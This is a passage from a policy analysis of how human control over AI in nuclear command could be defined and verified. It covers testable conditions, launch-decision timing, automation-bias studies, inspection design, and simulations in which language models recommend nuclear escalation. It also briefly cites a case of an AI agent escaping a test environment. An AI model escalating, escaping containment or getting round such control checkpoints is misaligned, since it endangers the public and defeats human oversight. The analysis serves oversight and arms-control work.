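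Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state was complying. The record of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, offers some support for this. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, quotes the agency's statement that it has handled large amounts of confidential information since 1970 without a substantiated leak. But a leak from a civilian reactor would usually expose commercial secrets, whereas a leak from a command centre could help an enemy disable a country's deterrent, and neither government is likely to accept even a small chance of that.

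### How much of the difficulty comes from AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin (2025) argues that any agreement limiting AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites could watch a rival build submarines and silos, but AI development happens indoors and is mostly civilian. On-site inspectors would have to see the code actually running on a computer to know what it was doing, and a determined adversary could easily disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that verification would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections.

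This argument is persuasive for limits on what software can do. An inspector who found a program that merged radar and satellite data could not easily tell how much officers relied on it, or whether it also ranked targets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that the more widely a state uses a technology, the more unrelated secrets an inspector can learn while checking it. Software is in every part of a modern command system, so inspecting it could expose many such secrets.

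Lin's argument is weaker when the question is whether a person must act. He notes that in all known systems the leader's order passes down a human chain of command, and some steps in that chain are physical, such as two officers turning keys in an American missile silo. An inspector could see the keys without reading any code, but could not rule out a hidden second route that bypassed them, so Lin is right that high confidence would be difficult. But "unverifiable" is too strong if it means inspectors could learn nothing useful.

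Perry World House is more optimistic about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. Its 2026 paper argues that the obstacles specific to new technology are real but "frequently overstated". AI changes quickly, but armed forces absorb it slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to capabilities that keep changing for years rather than months. Private companies complicate an agreement, but their standards and testing practices are partly public, so they are easier to cite than those of a classified programme.

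The paper answers only part of Lin's case, because its examples of overstated obstacles do not include verification. It weakens the claim that command software changes too fast for any agreement to keep up. The United States is replacing its command system through programmes that last many years, and negotiators could follow their general design. But a programmer could still alter one approval step in an afternoon, so slow procurement would help more with writing rules than with checking compliance.

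Secrecy can also delay governments in seeking rules. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil, 2019) uses this to explain why states usually control weapons that somebody already has instead of future ones. In Canfil's account, a state with a technological lead keeps its work secret so that rivals cannot copy it, but secrecy on both sides also makes it hard to judge how far behind the rivals are. By the time the leader discovers that others are catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in service. Early limits appeal mainly to unusually far-sighted states that expect to lose their lead soon. Canfil supports this with a formal model, data on early agreements since 1850, and the little-known cases of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems.

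The Lima statement is partly an exception, since both governments rejected machine control before either was known to have adopted it. But they could do so without giving up any program or revealing how far their work had progressed. Verification would require the disclosure that Canfil expects states to postpone. Delay would make inspection harder, because a few experimental programs would be easier to examine than software that had spread throughout the command system.

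### Whether leaders' self-interest is enough

One could argue that the Lima statement needs little verification because no leader wants to give up the launch decision. That decision is among a leader's greatest powers, and a program that could launch by itself would take some of that power away. Herbert Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide. Coe and Vaynman allow for this possibility in their model by setting aside states that would not arm even without a deal, because such states do not need one. In the numerical example, if the gain from cheating fell from 40 points to 10, there would be no temptation to cheat and no need for monitoring.

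This argument is strong in ordinary times. An automated launch system would expose its owner to the risk of a catastrophic error, and it would offer little benefit to a leader who expected to be alive and able to give orders.

The argument is weaker if a leader fears decapitation, a first strike that kills the leadership or cuts it off from its forces. He could switch on automatic retaliation in a crisis and still keep full control as long as he survived. He might even see the machine as carrying out his own decision. The idea has had high-level support, including from the Soviet official Oleg Belyakov, who pressed for such a system in 1985.

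A leader can prepare for a decapitation strike by giving launch authority to people he trusts instead of a machine, as the United States did when it put generals with that authority in aircraft. A leader who has purged as many senior officers as Xi has might find a machine less threatening than a general who can launch nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that Xi thinks this way, and China's long preference for strict central control counts against any system that could fire without him.

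Fear of decapitation also makes inspections less acceptable, because the leader with the most to gain from automation also has the most to lose if a rival learns how his command system would survive an attack. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the required detection rate rises while the highest tolerable rate falls. Self-interest would thus become a less reliable safeguard just when a government would be least willing to admit inspectors.

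Another difficulty is that leaders have sometimes delegated the launch decision. Under the Cold War arrangement that Blair described, presidents let American commanders order retaliation themselves, to make it more certain. A commander with this authority would have his own reasons to want software, because he might have a small staff, damaged communications and only a few minutes.

Much of the automation that matters would not need a leader's approval. The staff of a warning centre might let a program dismiss weak alerts, or a contractor might make "approve" the default when an officer does not respond in time. Neither would think they were taking a decision away from the president, who might never hear about the change. His wish to keep control protects him only against changes he knows about, so he would need a way to inspect his own command system even if no foreign inspector ever entered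 it.

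## Turning "human control" into conditions that can be tested

"Human control" can be tested only after it is turned into a list of statements about equipment and people, each of which an observation could show to be false. A president checking his own command system would need such a list as much as a foreign inspector would. The phrases governments use in place of "human control" set very different standards.

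### Four phrases in use

"Human in the loop" is the weakest phrase if taken literally. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin describes a fully automated chain from satellite and radar data to a high-confidence recommendation for the national leader. A human is in the loop because the leader decides, but the leader's only information is the software's output.

The phrase "positive human actions" in the US defense authorization act for 2025 means that a person must do something before the forces carry out a president's decision. This condition is the easiest to test because an action either happened or did not, although a person can act without knowing much.

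"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is the Pentagon's standard for conventional weapons. Su and colleagues explain that the Pentagon uses this wording because "in the loop" suggests that a person interacts with a weapon continuously from launch to impact, which is nearly impossible in practice. A commander can exercise judgment in advance, when deciding where and how to use the weapon. Applied to nuclear forces, the standard might allow a leader to set launch conditions beforehand and leave the rest to a machine. The government that runs the system also decides what is appropriate, so a rival would find it very hard to prove a breach.

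"Meaningful human control" is the most demanding phrase. The nearest thing to an agreed definition is a list of requirements in a 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons, which Su and colleagues summarise. Operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings. They must be able to exercise judgement, limit an attack's targets, duration, area and scale, change the mission, and interrupt or switch off the system. These requirements are for conventional weapons, and nobody can switch off a ballistic missile in flight, but most of them make sense before a nuclear launch. Lin prefers "meaningful" and "appropriate" to "in the loop", even without definitions, because they direct attention to what people are supposed to do.

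### Six conditions

The conditions in the table cover what the stronger phrases seem to require, in a form that somebody could check.

| Condition | Evidence that it holds | Evidence that it is broken |
|---|---|---|
| No valid launch order can exist without a human act | With every human input disconnected, the equipment cannot form an order that crews or weapons would accept | One automatic route produces an accepted order |
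| Software cannot produce that act | The act needs a physical key, or a code that no computer stores | A program using an officer's login, or an imitation of a leader's voice, gets an order accepted |
| The person sees evidence that does not come only from the AI | Direct sensor readings and reports from other people arrive separately | Every display and briefing draws on the same software |
| There is time to refuse | Timed exercises leave at least an agreed number of minutes | Exercises leave fewer, or the deadline passes during the briefing |
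| Refusal has effect | The process stops until a person restarts it | The request moves to someone else until somebody approves |
| No default sends the order if nobody responds | Silence changes nothing | A timer, a lost link or an absent officer moves the order forward |

The word "valid" is in the first row because a computer that drafts a launch message is harmless if the message will not match the sealed codes that the crews hold. Perimeter, as Blair described it, would have failed this condition. Tests can catch a violation, but they cannot rule out a hidden way for a computer to send a valid message.

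It has become harder to guarantee that software cannot imitate a human act. Shanahan warns about AI agents that operate across networks without direct human intervention, and about fake audio or video of political and military leaders. An officer's click on an approval button is reliable evidence of a human decision only if no program can click the button too. The US president's code card offers better protection, as long as nobody copies the codes onto a networked device.

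A rule about refusal has to specify whose refusal counts. US procedures do not let a missile crew overrule the president, so one crew's refusal is not supposed to cancel the order everywhere. But the president's refusal should stop the launch, and an officer who judges a warning to be false should be able to get that judgement to him. If the software treated a refusal like a lost connection and passed the request to the next person in line, every step would still involve a human, but the result would depend on whoever was most willing to launch.

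Under the ban on defaults, silence never sends an order, so a leader who runs out of time has in effect refused. The time condition is then needed to keep him from approving in a hurry. A milder default, such as a screen that opens with one strike option already selected, can add to the pressure to approve quickly without breaking the ban as written.

These are fixed rules of the kind that Saltini and Pan criticise, and a system could satisfy all six and still carry an unacceptable risk of accidental war. But Saltini and Pan also point out that regulators of civil nuclear reactors kept some fixed requirements when they moved to numerical safety targets, because they could not always define an objective measure of performance. Nuclear command is probably another case where such a measure cannot always be defined.

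### How many minutes are left

The time condition needs a number. For a decision to launch under attack, the minutes available are

T = F − (d + a + c + x),

where F is the missile's flight time, d the time to detect it, a the time to assess the warning, c the time to convene a conference and brief the leader, and x the time to authenticate the order, transmit it and launch.

Official timings for the steps between detection and launch are much harder to find than flight times, so the table uses assumed values for those steps. These values are chosen to fit analysts' estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

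| | Missile from Russia | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time (published estimate) | 30 | 15 |
| Detection (assumed) | 2 | 2 |
| Assessment (assumed) | 4 | 4 |
| Conference and briefing (assumed) | 3 | 3 |
| Authentication, transmission and launch (assumed) | 12 | 12 |
| Minutes left to decide | 9 | −6 |

The negative number means that even if the leader approved instantly, his missiles would leave six minutes after the attack landed. Even instant detection, assessment and briefing would give him only three minutes. Engineers could try to shorten the 12 minutes at the end, but some of that time is needed to confirm that the president gave the order and to have two people check it. Cutting those steps would weaken safeguards against an order that no human gave.

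The nine minutes in the first column also depend on officers finishing their assessment six minutes after launch. If they waited for radar to confirm a satellite detection, and the confirmation came ten minutes after launch, the leader would have five minutes instead of nine. Waiting for independent evidence therefore reduces the time to refuse, and a government could satisfy either condition at the expense of the other.

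A test of the time condition has to specify the assumed attack. If the parties agreed that a leader needs at least five minutes, the system in the example would pass only if the missile took at least 26 minutes to arrive. A government could pass the test for faster missiles by planning not to launch before impact, which would remove the deadline.

The same calculation may apply to China. Su and colleagues quote Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel in China's missile force, who said in 2020 that the country could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. He didn't say how much of that time the leadership would have to decide. Reacting quickly is a military achievement, but it can leave leaders too little time to decide, so a government might advertise its total reaction time while keeping the leader's share secret.

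### Evidence from outside the system

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, a partly automated network of early-warning satellites. Oko signalled that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The warning was false, and the usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the heat of missile engines. Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors. He later said that he had doubted the Americans would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he had not fully trusted the new system, and that ground radars had shown nothing.

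Petrov's case, which people often cite as proof that a human in the loop works, is better evidence that the human needs information from more than one source. He could compare Oko's report with the radars and with his own idea of what an attack would look like. An officer who saw only a merged verdict of "attack, high confidence" would have had much less reason to object. Petrov also did not have authority to launch, so he could only influence what his superiors believed. His good judgement shows that such judgement is possible, but one case can't establish how common it is.

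The American false alarm of 1979 is a harder test because it came from a training tape, which is designed to look like a real attack. Lin argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have accepted the tape as genuine, since a realistic tape supplies the readings that every sensor would produce. Two kinds of sensor do not help if the false data enters after both of them. Somebody has to check the warning against a source outside that data, for example by telephoning a radar crew and asking what is on their own screens. An independent channel therefore has to bypass the computer that merges the readings as well as the AI that interprets them.

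### How readily people follow AI advice

People may defer to a machine even when they have good evidence. To measure this in a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds, each giving them seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

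After each answer, most participants received a suggestion, which could be right or wrong, and could then change their answer. The suggestion came from either an AI or a human analyst. The instructions described this source as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing and training. Participants in a control condition received no suggestion.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI switched about 20 percent of the time, those with a little more about 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the middle group's higher rate as overconfidence among people who know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits. People who got every practice round wrong followed AI advice over 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect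 scores.

Switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. People also deferred to other humans, and when the adviser was supposedly well trained, they switched more often for a human than for an AI. The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with nothing at stake.

A follow-up study of future officers partly answers that last objection. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main comparison used rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer and the picture showed enough to settle the question. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent.

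Those percentages understate the problem because they include the rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI background. The gap is encouraging about military training, although the experiment cannot show that training caused it. Cadets still followed about one in twelve wrong recommendations, even though they could have checked them. A second officer would help only if the two made their mistakes independently, and officers who watch the same display and follow the same procedure often will not.

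The cadets made the opposite error far more often, rejecting correct advice in 44.4 percent of the rounds in the main comparison, almost the same rate as the public. Kahn and colleagues see this error in the *Vincennes* disaster of 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected the output under extreme stress. In nuclear warning, a leader who wrongly dismisses a real attack may still be able to retaliate with surviving forces, but one who believes a false alarm and launches cannot recall his missiles.

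More reliable software may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people wrongly deferred more often to automation that was consistently accurate than to automation whose accuracy varied. Officers might therefore be least prepared to question a warning program that had been right for ten years. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described an adviser as well tested. Deferring more to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it means that an official certificate of reliability would itself increase deference.

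One practical test would be to plant errors in exercises and record how many the officers catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing AI with its human operators under conditions as close as possible to real use, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. Showing with 95 percent confidence that officers miss fewer than 1 planted error in 100 would require them to catch about 300 in a row. They also could not be told which exercises contained errors, since people check more carefully when they expect a trick.

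### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The danger of deferring to software also depends on what it recommends. Several recent experiments have tested what large language models recommend in simulated nuclear crises.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

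Claude reached at least the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and in two other cases GPT-5.2 made an already extreme move that an accident turned into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

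GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. The number of games was also small. If the effect is real, it matters for launch under attack, where a model would be advising under a deadline and the leader would have the least time to question its advice.

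A much larger experiment found more restraint. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied the countries and wording and ran every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Nuclear threats were far more common, making up 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

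The two results are compatible because the studies had different designs. Payne's models played long games against opponents who deceived and attacked them, and he counted a game if it crossed the threshold even once. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single choice from five options. A model that rarely recommends a nuclear strike in a single answer could still recommend one after dozens of turns.

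The more useful finding for human control may be that the advice was unstable. All five runs of the same escalation question produced the same answer only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not see that asking again might produce different advice. Showing the officer several runs would be a simple improvement, although consistent advice is not necessarily cautious. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

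The answers also depended on details that had little to do with the crisis itself. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear options was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, since a quarter of the answers the researchers sampled for China cited its no-first-use policy. Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. American and Chinese officers could therefore get different advice from the same model.

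None of these experiments shows what a military system would do. Armed forces would add their own instructions, data and limits, and the results apply only to the model versions tested. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their format left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China war game without nuclear weapons and found that the models could be more aggressive.

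The games also do not measure human control, because no person in them could accept or reject the advice. To measure it, researchers would have to give a model's recommendation to some officers but not others and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues list studies of this kind as future work. The existing simulations are good evidence that a leader needs to be able to refuse a model's advice, but they provide no evidence about whether the leader would do so.

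### Which conditions depend on design and which on people

The next table compares the phrases with the six conditions and shows what each condition mainly depends on. It omits "human in the loop" because the meaning of that phrase varies too much. The entries are one reasonable reading, since the governments have not defined their terms this precisely.

| Condition | Positive human action | Appropriate human judgment | Meaningful human control | Depends mainly on |
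|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order without a human act | Required | Unclear if set in advance | Required | Equipment |
| Software cannot produce the act | Implied | Unclear | Implied | Equipment and care of codes |
| Independent evidence | Not required | Possibly | Required | Equipment and training |
| Time to refuse | Not required | Possibly | Required | Nuclear posture and procedure |
| Refusal has effect | Partly | Possibly | Required | Equipment and culture |
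| No default | Required | Unclear if set in advance | Required | Equipment |

The conditions that depend on equipment are the ones that "positive human action" already covers, and they stay much the same whoever is on duty, so the narrow American phrase is a good starting point for an agreement. Its weakness is that Lin's fully automated chain would satisfy it as long as the leader had to turn a key at the end.

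The other conditions need both equipment and people. Engineers can install a separate radar display, but officers have to look at it and know what to do when its readings differ from the software's output. Reviewing written procedures can partly substitute for observing the officers' habits. Kahn and colleagues point out that if the rules instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than the operator. A reviewer with access to those rules could find such an instruction without testing anyone.

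Culture is harder to document. An officer will report a suspected false alarm more readily if he does not expect punishment for being wrong. Petrov later said that his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm. The automation experiments are of little use for comparing the two countries on this point because they included American cadets and a sample of urban Chinese adults, but no Chinese officers.

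## How an inspection of a command system would proceed

An inspection could start most easily with the conditions that depend on equipment. The narrowest of these is that no valid launch order can exist without a human act. Inspectors could check this without judging how well anyone thinks and without access to the host's warning and planning software. There is no public record of a government letting a rival inspect its nuclear command system, so any procedure has to borrow from missile treaties and the US Air Force's checks on its own weapon software, and fill the gaps with untried proposals.

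| Step | What the host opens | What it risks | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the boundary | An outline of its order routes | Showing how many routes an enemy must cut | None known between rivals |
| Exchange declarations | A list of components, functions and places | Handing over a target list | Tried for missiles and bombers |
| Choose what to inspect | Declared sites, at short notice | Disruption, and visits aimed at spying | Tried for missiles and bombers |
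| Examine hardware and software | The wiring and code that form an order | Revealing weaknesses to an attacker | Tried within the US Air Force |
| Withhold the human step | A working part of the force | Revealing procedures and timing | Simulated launches tried at home; withholding the step exists on paper |
| Seal what inspectors examined | A record or sensor that stays behind | Leaving a listening device in place | File comparison tried at home; sensors exist on paper |
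| Report and recheck | Notice of later changes | Showing when a system is under repair | Joint reports tried; software notices exist on paper |

### Agreeing the boundary

The parties first have to agree on which equipment the inspection will cover. They could include all 250 or so systems in American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), only the chain from the president's order to the weapon, or only the devices that can create, authenticate or transmit an order. Including everything would let a rival inspect satellites and radars without helping to verify human control. The last option is enough, provided the list of devices is complete.

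The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) already contains a rule for sorting components in this way. The manual binds everyone who builds or changes software for the US Air Force's nuclear weapons. It covers "critical signals", which ready, arm or launch a weapon or make it safe again. A component affects such a signal only if it interprets the signal or could alter it without the receiver detecting the change. A converter that changes an encrypted signal from one digital form to another does neither, so the rule does not cover it.

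By the same test, negotiators could leave many relays and antennas off the list. But unless the receivers reject old messages, the list should include any relay that could store a genuine order and resend it later, since a relay can do this without being able to decode the order.

The list should also include back-up routes for sending launch orders. *Proving credibility*, from Minot Air Force Base, describes a simulated launch in which crews sent test commands from underground control centres and from an E-6B aircraft, which can launch the whole Minuteman force remotely. Inspectors who visited only the underground centres would miss the aircraft. The Chinese list would look different, because many Chinese warheads are in storage and people would have to move them before an order to use them could take effect. The two governments would have to accept lists of different lengths, and each might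 suspect the other of hiding something.

The boundary will also move. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon's strategy for linking sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces includes a plan to integrate NC3. Once conventional and nuclear networks share equipment, a device that mostly handles ordinary traffic might also be able to transmit a launch order.

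The host may not know its own system well enough to draw the line, so an omission from the list could be an honest mistake. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost contact with the nuclear forces but "really can't effectively explain" why the system worked so well. Engineers had built it 50 years earlier, through different pathways and structures. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes 2026), a study of the command's rules for testing nuclear weapons, quotes this testimony.

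The two sides could discuss the boundary without any visits, but even an outline of the system has military value. For example, a rival that knew a launch order could travel by only four routes would know how many it had to cut.

### Exchanging declarations

Each side would then list the components inside the boundary. The expired New START treaty provides a tested model. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the host marked every long-range missile and heavy bomber with a permanent identifier and gave the other side the identifier data. The host also supplied scale diagrams of its sites, showing coordinates, inspection boundaries and the outlines of underground structures that could hold declared items.

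A declaration for a command system would need to list each component's identifier, location and software version. It would also have to specify whether the component can create, authenticate or transmit an order, and where in the process a human acts. The Air Force requires something similar of its own programme offices, which must trace each critical signal from an authorised person's action to its effect on the weapon. The trace has to list every component on the way, what each could do to the signal, and what protects it. American engineers have therefore already done part of the work for the weapons themselves. The Air Force manual does not cover the steps by which a president's choice becomes an order, so somebody would have to extend the trace to include them.

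The host could limit what it reveals. At a minimum, it could give a count of components by function. It could also describe each component but withhold its location until inspectors pick it. A full declaration with site diagrams would allow the strongest checks, but it would also be the most useful to an attacker.

Declaring missiles was less dangerous than declaring command equipment would be, because satellites can see silos and bomber bases anyway, while command equipment often depends on staying hidden. A declaration would also bring facts together, and even harmless facts can become secret when combined. Because of this risk, Strategic Command withheld some unclassified parts of the testing instruction that Hayes studied.

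The parties would probably have to begin with less than they want, perhaps with a first exchange that covers only one type of launch control centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a similar body for AI, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

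### Choosing what to inspect

New START also offers a tested method for choosing sites. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. In the treaty's second year the United States carried out 14 and Russia 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. A team planning back-to-back inspections had to name the first site within four hours of reaching its point of entry. The host had to get the team to a site within 24 hours of the team choosing it. The short notice was meant to leave the host little time to hide a missile.

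A day is long enough to change software, so the parties could exchange a digital fingerprint of each component's program along with the declaration, before anyone picks a site. If a program did not match its fingerprint on the day of the inspection, the inspectors would know that somebody had changed it. The choice of site should be at least partly random, so that the host cannot guess which components will not be inspected.

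An invented example shows how much a sample can reveal. Suppose the host declares 40 components and 2 of them break the rule, because each can send an order without a human act. Inspectors examine 10. They find nothing only if both faulty components are among the 30 they leave alone. The chance of that is 30/40 for the first and then 29/39 for the second, so the chance of finding at least one is

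1 − (30 × 29)/(40 × 39) ≈ 0.44, or 44 percent.

If two of a command system's 40 components broke the rule on human control, inspectors who examined 10 at random would have about a 44 percent chance of finding at least one violation. Inspecting 20 components raises the chance to about 76 percent, and reaching 90 percent takes 27. If only one component broke the rule, inspecting 10 would find it a quarter of the time. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every violation they examine. If they recognised each one only four times in five, the 44 percent chance would fall to about 36 percent.

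For comparison, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted 35 Russian sites subject to inspection under New START. If all 18 American inspections in a year had gone to different sites, a single site in violation would have had about a 51 percent chance of being visited. Those odds were useful for missiles, because a militarily important violation would have involved many of them. But in a command system, a single component that could launch weapons by itself would defeat the purpose of the rule.

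Random sampling covers only what is on the declared list, so inspectors would also need a right to visit places the host never declared. START I, the 1991 predecessor of New START, provided for "suspect site" inspections, according to a list reproduced in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows one member to demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but no member has ever carried one out, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). A host would fear that a rival might use such a right just to see inside a headquarters, and would have a good excuse to refuse.

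### Examining hardware and software

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, introduced several methods for this step. Mittelsteadt was responding to a common argument that inspectors would need to see every line of a weapon's code, because any part they did not see could hide a program that controls the rest. Armed forces would never agree to that, so verification looked impossible.

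He answered that inspectors need to see only the subsystems that perform the function in question, which he calls "verification zones". The rest of the machine is a "quarantine zone", which stays closed and which inspectors assume contains AI. They then trace where the verification zones get their instructions. In his example of an armed drone, they examine the subsystem that releases weapons but not the one that manages fuel. If a quarantine zone can send the command to fire, the drone fails the inspection.

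This arrangement suits the narrow claim about nuclear orders. The open zone would contain the equipment that forms and authenticates an order. Warning, planning and decision-support software would stay in the closed zone, along with many of the secrets that make inspection dangerous. A screen in the closed zone could show an officer a recommendation, but no cable or data channel could run from it to the order equipment.

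The parties could separate the zones physically, by not connecting them, or digitally, by sending all instructions through what Mittelsteadt calls a verification checkpoint, a small program that accepts only certain commands from certain sources. The program could be short enough for an inspector to read and understand. Mittelsteadt also describes a mixed version, the "centaur checkpoint", which might let a navigation AI pass along target coordinates but block it from sending a command to fire. The mixed version is riskier for nuclear orders, because a person who approves an attack might not notice that software had changed the target.

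Inspectors who check connections do not have to trust the AI on the other side of them. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* argues that assurances about how a model behaves are insufficient, and that layers of separation must keep AI tools away from functions outside their role. It cites a recent case of an OpenAI agent escaping a test environment and reaching outside infrastructure, though it adds that the case does not show that a language model could penetrate nuclear command.

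Mittelsteadt presents his zones as a starting point for engineers, and they have not been implemented. He acknowledges that current systems may be too interconnected to divide, and that sending everything through one point could slow them down. Designers could more easily build zones into a new system, so the current rebuilding of American NC3 is a better opportunity than a later refit.

He also assumes that governments will keep their top secrets out of any zone they open. That is harder here because the equipment that authenticates an order handles some of a state's most closely guarded codes. An Air Force rule would help by barring software from containing a directly usable form of the signal pattern that begins to ready a weapon. Software may assemble the pattern only after an operator acts. An inspector could in principle read such code without learning the pattern, and the requirement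 that an operator act first is close to the claim that the inspection is meant to check.

Mittelsteadt's least intrusive option is to open the equipment and look for chips designed to run AI, which would show inspectors much less than reading the code would. He recommends this only as a first pass, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly. The check is even weaker for launch orders, because a simple timer could break the rule without any AI chip.

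The Air Force's own method for its most sensitive software, the nuclear safety cross-check analysis, is at the other extreme. A separate organisation looks for errors and deliberate sabotage. It rebuilds the program from source code and compares the result, bit for bit, with the version the developer delivered. For at least three years, the developer may not employ anyone from the checking team on the same work. When developers obtain the tools that turn source code into a working program, they must also prevent suppliers from planting malicious code, for example by buying the tools without revealing what they are for.

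The Air Force takes these precautions against hidden code even in programs it paid for. A foreign inspector would have more reason to suspect hidden code and much less access. The cross-check runs throughout a weapon's development and requires source code, build tools and representative hardware. A visiting team might rebuild one small checkpoint program, but could not repeat the whole analysis. The Air Force also wants auditors to be able to understand all source code. That standard would be hard to meet for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on huge sets of numbers.

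Even this strict method allows some automation. The final signal to launch or release a weapon normally requires two distinct human actions that nobody could perform by accident, but software may send the signal automatically if people took those actions earlier in the sequence. A treaty would therefore have to specify which human act it requires. Otherwise, parties with quite different systems could pass the same inspection.

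### Newer proposals

Researchers have more recently called for wider access, because they are concerned with what AI models do as well as what they can reach. Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, contrast AI with missile inspections under the INF Treaty, in which inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons. An AI model emits nothing comparable that would show whether it will escalate a conflict, and the methods for interpreting its internal workings are not yet mature enough to persuade experts in general.

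A study covered in Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* proposes that governments agree on which parts of a military AI system to share for inspection, such as the code, the training data, the logs and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The study also suggests monitoring the computing power used for military AI, which the article compares to monitoring nuclear material.

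Most of this is unnecessary for verifying the narrow claim. If no model has a route into the order equipment, inspectors do not need its weights. Computing power is also a poor guide, because a simple rule for automatic launch would use almost none. Fujimoto and Benz treat the link between computing power and military risk as a hypothesis for researchers to test. Their proposals would matter more if the parties wanted to verify that a warning or planning model gave sound advice, which is a much more ambitious goal.

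Other proposals deal with places unlike a command centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests that inspectors visit large data centres and check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. The principle of random sampling still applies, but a launch control centre has no comparable racks to choose from. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production facilities as highly feasible within two to four years, with lack of political will and loss of privacy as the likely main barriers. It deals with new weapons that AI might help to build, but the same two barriers make up most of the difficulty of inspecting a command system.

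### Withholding the human step

Inspectors could watch an exercise to check whether the system behaves as they would expect from reading its code. The United States already runs a suitable exercise, Simulated Electronic Launch Minuteman, about twice a year. In June 2026, crews at Minot worked through a full launch procedure without launching a missile (Davies 2026).

*Team Minot validates deterrent capability* (Schochenmaier and Lebens, 2016) describes an earlier test. The squadron took two launch control centres and six missiles off alert. Maintenance teams physically isolated them from the rest of the force, so that no test command could reach an operational missile. Crews replaced the normal control panels with test panels and could then send real commands. The test took two days, and maintenance before and after it took over 1,500 hours of work. In a similar test, technicians also put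 a mechanical barrier between each warhead and its missile's guidance set, according to *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, an account from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

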